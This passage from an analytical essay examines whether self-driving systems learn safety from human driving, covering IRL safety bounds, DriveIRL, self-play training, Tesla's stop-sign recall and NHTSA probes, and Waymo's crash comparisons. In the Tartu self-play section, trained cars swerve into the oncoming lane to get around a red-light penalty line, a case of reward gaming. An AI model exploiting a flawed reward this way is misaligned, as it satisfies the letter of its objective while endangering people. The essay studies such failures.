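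Their starting assumptions matter even more. They scale every reward function to the same total size and treat all of them as equally likely before seeing any driving. With the six features in the motorway test, the chance that the weight on collisions is 10,000 times the other five combined is less than one in a billion billion. Watching safe driving hardly changes that chance, because a driver who minds crashes 100 times as much as everything else drives almost exactly like one who minds them 10,000 times as much. So the bound would practically never allow for a penalty like the stop-sign driver's. An engineer could fix this by changing the starting assumptions, but would then be setting the severity of a crash by hand.

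The bound also depends on an accurate model of the human. When one in five of the demonstrator's actions was random and the learner assumed the choices were near-perfect, the bound was often lower than the true loss. A systematic mistake could be worse. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) proposes that a robot keep requesting demonstrations until its bound falls below a safety limit. A robot learning from the stop-sign driver would stop too soon because it would underestimate how bad a crash is.

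### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

The self-driving company Motional tested DriveIRL, a planner based on IRL, on a public road. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first of its kind to drive a car in dense city traffic. It works in three stages.

First, a hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 paths, or trajectories, for the next few seconds. They all follow the planned route and range from hard braking to moderate acceleration.

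A hand-written safety filter then removes the dangerous ones. It imagines that the car follows a trajectory for one second and then brakes firmly, while the vehicle ahead brakes harder. If the gap would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the trajectory. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second. The vehicle ahead, braking at 3.5 m/s², stops after about 14 metres. The car covers 10 metres in the first second and another 20 while braking at 2.5 m/s². It therefore needs a gap of at least

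30 − 14.3 + 1.5 ≈ 17 metres

or slightly more, because the filter also limits how suddenly the car can start to brake. The filter does not use any estimate of what drivers value.

Finally, a small neural network scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Motional trained the network on about 556 hours of driving by skilled humans in Las Vegas, using the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes.

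Phan-Minh and colleagues wanted the network to learn things that are hard to specify, such as how much room to leave and how quickly to accelerate. They relied on the other two stages to handle "obviously unsafe behavior."

They then replayed 3,000 recorded scenes with the planner in control of one car.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed in lane | 16.1% | 16.6% |
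| Standard hand-written rule for following traffic | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| DriveIRL without the safety filter | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| DriveIRL with the safety filter | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The learned score avoids most of the collisions that a car holding its speed would have, and the filter removes about two-thirds of the rest. However, a hand-written rule does nearly as well as the learned score, and one of the score's inputs was a hand-designed estimate of the time until the car would hit something. In a separate test on 1,000 scenes, removing that input raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%.

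The engineers had also used a hand-written test to remove possibly unsafe examples from the training data. The network learns from whichever proposed trajectory is closest to what the human did, and that trajectory is sometimes unsafe. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left the possibly unsafe examples in, the collision rate rose to 3.6%.

On the Strip, a trained operator sat ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of something it did. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules of the test required it. This is an achievement in heavy traffic, but the drives were far too short to measure the risk of fatal crashes, which happen once in 59 million miles in the US. The training data is also too limited for this. Even at an average of 30 mph, 556 hours of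 driving would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of including a fatal crash at that rate.

### Driving learned without watching drivers

In 2022, researchers at Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning, rewarding their program for results as well as for resembling human drivers. Such hybrids usually still get most of their training signal from recordings. Some researchers have since trained driving programs without recordings.

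In self-play, copies of one program share a simulated road and learn from the consequences of what they do to each other. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this with a simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It put up to 150 road users on each map, and a full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

The program learned without any human driving data, using a reward that engineers had written. The reward gave credit for reaching destinations and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. The weights on these terms varied at random between road users, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Since none of them had access to the others' weights, each had to learn to cope with bad drivers.

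Self-play supplies the crashes that recordings rarely contain, because beginners in simulation crash constantly and nobody gets hurt. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also discarded up to 80% of the simulated experience, keeping the moments when the choice of action mattered. Most of the ordinary driving that fills a company's recordings is of little use for this kind of training.

The resulting policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three standard benchmarks, two of them built from recorded human traffic. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, the benchmark's simulated cars drove into it or the scene began with a collision already under way.

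Practice also teaches a car to recover from mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a planner when the car starts too close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained by imitation drifts off the road. Expert drivers rarely get into that position, so their recordings seldom show how to get out of it.

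Several projects in 2026 followed the same approach. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses real road maps but no recorded trajectories, and *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own rewards and ways of moving. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, may not be essential, though. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that it gave no consistent advantage over training one car among recorded and rule-following traffic. If that holds up, the main benefit comes from practising in simulation with a reward for driving well.

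### What happens when engineers leave something out

Writing the reward by hand brings back the problem IRL was supposed to solve. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the Gigaflow approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. They had much less computing power, and their models scored about 30 out of 100 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93.

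Some of the failures came from the reward. The researchers penalised cars for crossing a line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to go around the line. Most of the other violations occurred because the researchers and the benchmark defined running a red light differently.

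Training had not penalised the cars for ignoring stop signs, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car went through when it had no one to give way to. In another 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had learned much, but not all, of what a stop sign is for by learning to avoid collisions.

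Even a reward that includes the right things can give them the wrong weights. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used about the simplest reward possible, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Taken literally, this reward favours two trades that no sane driver would accept. It makes a journey with a 49% chance of a crash better than staying at home. It also encourages cars to hurry, since later rewards count for less. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, arriving one second sooner would be worth nearly a 5% risk of crashing.

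The policy did drive fast, finishing its journeys in 38 time steps on average, and it squeezed through narrow gaps in traffic. It usually avoided crashing because most scenes also offer a safe way through, but its at-fault collision rate was 2.1%.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues then trained a second program to copy a small amount of human driving, and penalised the self-play policy for differing too much from it. They measured this difference with the KL divergence, which Hong and colleagues also applied to human models. The table shows how often each policy caused a collision in 10,000 scenes where the other road users followed recorded human paths.

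| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play kept close to human driving | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play kept close to human driving | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play kept close to human driving | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut collisions by two-thirds and made the remaining ones much less severe. Under pure self-play, about 50 of the 213 collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With three hours or less of human driving, only about one of 62 collisions did.

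Half an hour of ordinary driving can't have taught the policy how bad a crash is, and the crash penalty was −1 with or without the recordings. With them, the cars took 64 steps instead of 38, left larger gaps and gave way at junctions. I think the recordings corrected for the engineers' reward, which made hurrying far too attractive. In that sense the policy picked up something drivers value by staying close to their behaviour, without inferring a reward function.

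Resembling people more closely did not make a policy safer. The imitation program trained on 52 days of recordings scored highest for realism, at 0.755 compared with 0.725 for self-play with human data, but it caused more than twice as many collisions. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies which only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It therefore also keeps self-play close to human driving, but uses a large model of human drivers to do so.

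These results come from simulation, in which the recorded road users can't react to the car. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the policies that used human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

### Inferred values or engineered safety?

Without the filter, DriveIRL's learned score led to collisions less often than a hand-written rule did. Recordings of human driving also made self-play considerably safer. Both results suggest that human driving contains useful information about safety that engineers had failed to write down.

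But engineers built the goal of avoiding crashes into every one of these systems. In DriveIRL they used the filter, the time-to-collision input and the choice of training examples, and in self-play they used the penalty. Engineers still do this. PlusAI (2026), which makes self-driving software for trucks, says that its self-play planner proposes several trajectories and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck commits to one. None of these results shows a machine becoming safer because it had a better model of drivers' mistakes.

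The evidence therefore suggests that crash avoidance comes mainly from engineering, while human driving supplies pace, spacing and courtesy. This is encouraging for driving but less so for IRL. Engineers could add the missing penalty because they already knew what a crash was. Hanslope and Aitchison were concerned with settings where nobody can list the catastrophes in advance, so a hand-written filter would have nothing to check for.

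A fair test would keep the simulator, the neural network and the amount of practice the same, and change only where the penalty for a crash comes from. One version would infer the penalty from recordings with the Boltzmann-rational model, another would infer it with a human model that allows for misjudged risks, and a third would use a penalty chosen by engineers. The researchers would run each version with and without a safety filter. For the two that infer the penalty, they would also have to stop removing unsafe examples from the recordings. Ending the simulation at a crash also acts as a penalty, because the car loses all its later rewards, so they would need to handle this the same way in every version.

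The test scenes should include hazards that the recorded drivers are known to underestimate, such as blind junctions, and the researchers should count severe collisions separately from scrapes. If the better human model prevents severe collisions with the filter switched off, and does nearly as well as the engineers' penalty, then inferring values is partly responsible for the safety. If both inferred versions keep crashing until someone adds the penalty or the filter, the safety comes from those additions.

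## What self-driving cars on public roads show

Tesla and Waymo have both put large numbers of cars on public roads, but their records measure different things. In a privately owned Tesla, the Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers and brakes while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Its record therefore depends partly on that person. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

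### A rolling stop that engineers designed

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through stop signs. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, a car could cross an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph. The owner had to switch the function on first, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to have good visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

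Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and a software update switched the function off. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function.

Engineers took something drivers do, decided when it was acceptable and wrote it as a rule, so the cars did not learn this bad habit by imitating drivers. According to the recall report, the function "is designed to allow" a car through without stopping.

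The case therefore shows that a hand-written rule can contain the same kind of misjudgement as a learned one, and isn't evidence that learning from people copies their mistakes. Several of the conditions depended on what the car detected, so they could be met with a cyclist nearby if the cameras missed the cyclist. But unlike a neural network trained on human driving, the rule had a list of conditions that regulators could read, and Tesla could remove the behaviour by disabling one function.

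### Choosing which drivers to copy

Tesla was soon building such a network. *Cars that learn from humans*, a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, describes a planner that chose its path by imitating what people had done in similar situations. The team found that the planner needed at least a million video clips to work well. In one demonstration, it steered around bins and fallen traffic cones, crossing lane lines when necessary.

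Copying human drivers is useful because they know when to break a rule. But they also break rules when they shouldn't, so Tesla's engineers did not want the network to learn from all of their driving. One engineer, Dhaval Shroff, said Tesla used data from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Workers graded the driving clips, and Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

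Stop signs were a particular problem. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports on a livestreamed drive in which Musk showed an early version of the new software. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the software team, cited data Tesla had analysed and said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the painted line.

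These accounts confirm that Tesla selected its training examples and gave the network special training for stop signs. They don't establish that this training consisted of hand-picked full stops, because Kothari does not describe the method. The 0.5% is a company figure that Elluswamy mentioned in passing.

If the figure is right, though, the selection would have to be drastic. Of a million recordings of drivers at stop signs, only 5,000 would show a full stop, and a network that copied them in proportion would stop at one sign in 200. Suppose the engineers want it to stop 99% of the time. The odds of stopping in the recordings are 1 to 199 and the odds they want are 99 to 1, so each full stop must count for

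99 × 199 = 19,701

times as much as each roll.

An IRL program would be just as sensitive to this choice. With β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational model would infer that rolling is worth ln 199 (about 5.3) more than stopping from the original recordings, and that stopping is worth ln 99 (about 4.6) more than rolling from the reweighted ones. The engineers would have reversed the inferred preference by deciding which of the drivers' actions to count, even though the drivers behaved the same way in both cases.

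That decision is a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. At stop signs it has a clear basis, because the law requires a full stop. The five-star standard is vaguer. A passenger may give five stars for a smooth roll through an empty junction, and a grader who underestimates the risk of a crash, as the driver did, will approve the clip.

Tesla's measure of progress, the number of miles between human interventions, had a similar weakness. Musk told the team to maximise it. It counts a lack of intervention as approval, but a driver who underestimates the danger of a junction won't take over when the car rolls through it. People also intervene when a car is too careful. On a test drive in April 2023, Musk tapped the accelerator because the car was too deferential at a four-way stop.

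People who review the driving footage can be harder to satisfy than people in the car. *Tesla FSD is so good its trainers won't ride in it* (Weisberger, 2026) reports that Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, and seven said they would not trust the system to drive them.

### What US regulators have found

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD for breaking traffic laws, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, the car ran a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic.

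A network could have copied both behaviours from people, but some details suggest another cause. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A habit copied from drivers in general should appear at many junctions, so the cause at this one could be an unusual layout or a traffic light that is hard to read. At least some of the cars also stopped fully before driving through the red light.

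By December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, and it sent Tesla 11 requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks what each car that crashed had perceived, whether the perception was accurate and what the car planned to do. It also asks how many miles people drive with FSD on, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. None of the requests mentions training data, although one asks for every relevant change to the software and the reason for it. Tesla twice got more time to answer, and Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) gives the later deadline as March 9, 2026.

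A second investigation concerns poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically comes before a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents still to examine. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's responses, in which the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine listed crashes. A better model of human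 mistakes would not fix these failures of perception.

In October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition about Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four reports of speeding and no crashes. Of all these allegations, speeding past schools looks most like something a car would learn from human drivers, but a car that misread the sign or didn't know the school's hours would also speed.

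The fatal crashes are harder still to interpret. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, according to Tesla's data, driver assistance was on when the car killed an 82-year-old in New Jersey, but this doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes. Human drivers rarely stop there, and Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same obstacle in November, when three more deaths came to light.

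Tesla says FSD is far safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing Reuters, called the analysis behind that claim "weak and misleading" in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has published much more about its safety. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 185 for Waymo's cars, or about 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

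The gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

These are all Waymo's own figures, and the 1,026 is an estimate of crashes that never happened. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2024) describes how Waymo researchers approach such estimates. They divided police-reported crashes by the estimated miles people drive in the same areas, limited the comparison to similar vehicles and roads, and adjusted for crashes not reported to the police.

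That adjustment matters, but it probably doesn't overturn the result. If it had raised the number of crashes expected from human drivers by half, removing it would leave 684, and Waymo's cars would still have had 73% fewer.

The human figure also includes drivers who were drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones. A self-driving car can beat that average just because it doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, without any better model of what careful drivers value.

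An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The advantage may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), suggests that Austin is an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

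Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. At the national rate of one driver in a fatal crash for every 59 million miles, human drivers would have been in about 4.6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. One or two crashes more or fewer would change the result considerably, and the national rate includes rural roads where Waymo's cars don't go.

### Police cars on a closed freeway

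On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix.

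The freeway incidents don't contradict the 82% figure, because they happened after the period it covers and injured nobody. The figure is based on injuries, so it leaves out dangerous acts that don't hurt anyone.

Even failures that cause injuries may hardly affect the average. Suppose a car meets some unusual situation once in a million miles and injures someone one time in ten, while a human driver would injure someone one time in a thousand. This adds 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to the car's 0.7, so its overall advantage falls only from 82% to about 79%, although it is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver in that situation. If the situation could kill many people at once, the average would be a poor guide to whether the car is safe enough.

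The cars probably did not copy this behaviour from human drivers, since most people stop when the police block the road. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few such scenes, so a shortage of examples is a more plausible explanation, though only Waymo has the data to confirm it.

Little of the good record can be credited to IRL, either. Waymo's researchers have combined imitation with rewards for driving well, and the company also chooses where its cars operate and can withdraw them from roads they handle badly, as it did in November. The record shows that a company can build a car that injures far fewer people than human drivers do, but not how much of that safety comes from what the car learned from people and how much from what engineers added.

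### How to tell whether a car copied a fault

Companies could settle many of these cases by publishing data, starting with the car's logs from the seconds before a failure. If the car never detected the stop sign, the fault lies in its perception, but if it detected the sign and planned to drive through anyway, it may have learned to do so from people. NHTSA has asked Tesla for this information about crashes, but companies can ask the agency to keep what they send confidential.

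The next step is to compare the car with human drivers at the same junctions. Suppose people roll through the stop sign at an open junction 90% of the time and at a blind one 40% of the time. A car that does so 85% and 38% of the time is behaving much as people do. A car that fails to stop 3% of the time at both, mostly when the sun is low, probably has trouble seeing the sign.

A close match between how the cars drive and how people drive still wouldn't prove that the cars had copied people. The self-play cars that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu had never seen a human drive, yet they went through stop signs when there was nobody to give way to. Cars and people can develop the same habit separately because it saves time.

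The most direct test is to train the network twice, once with the recordings of rolling stops and once without, and keep everything else the same. If only the car trained without them stops properly, the recordings caused the fault. Outsiders can't run this test, but a company could publish the result, along with the share of its stop-sign clips that show a full stop, before and after selection. Even without retraining, if 99% of the selected clips showed full stops and the car still rolled through a fifth of all signs, copying would be an unlikely explanation.
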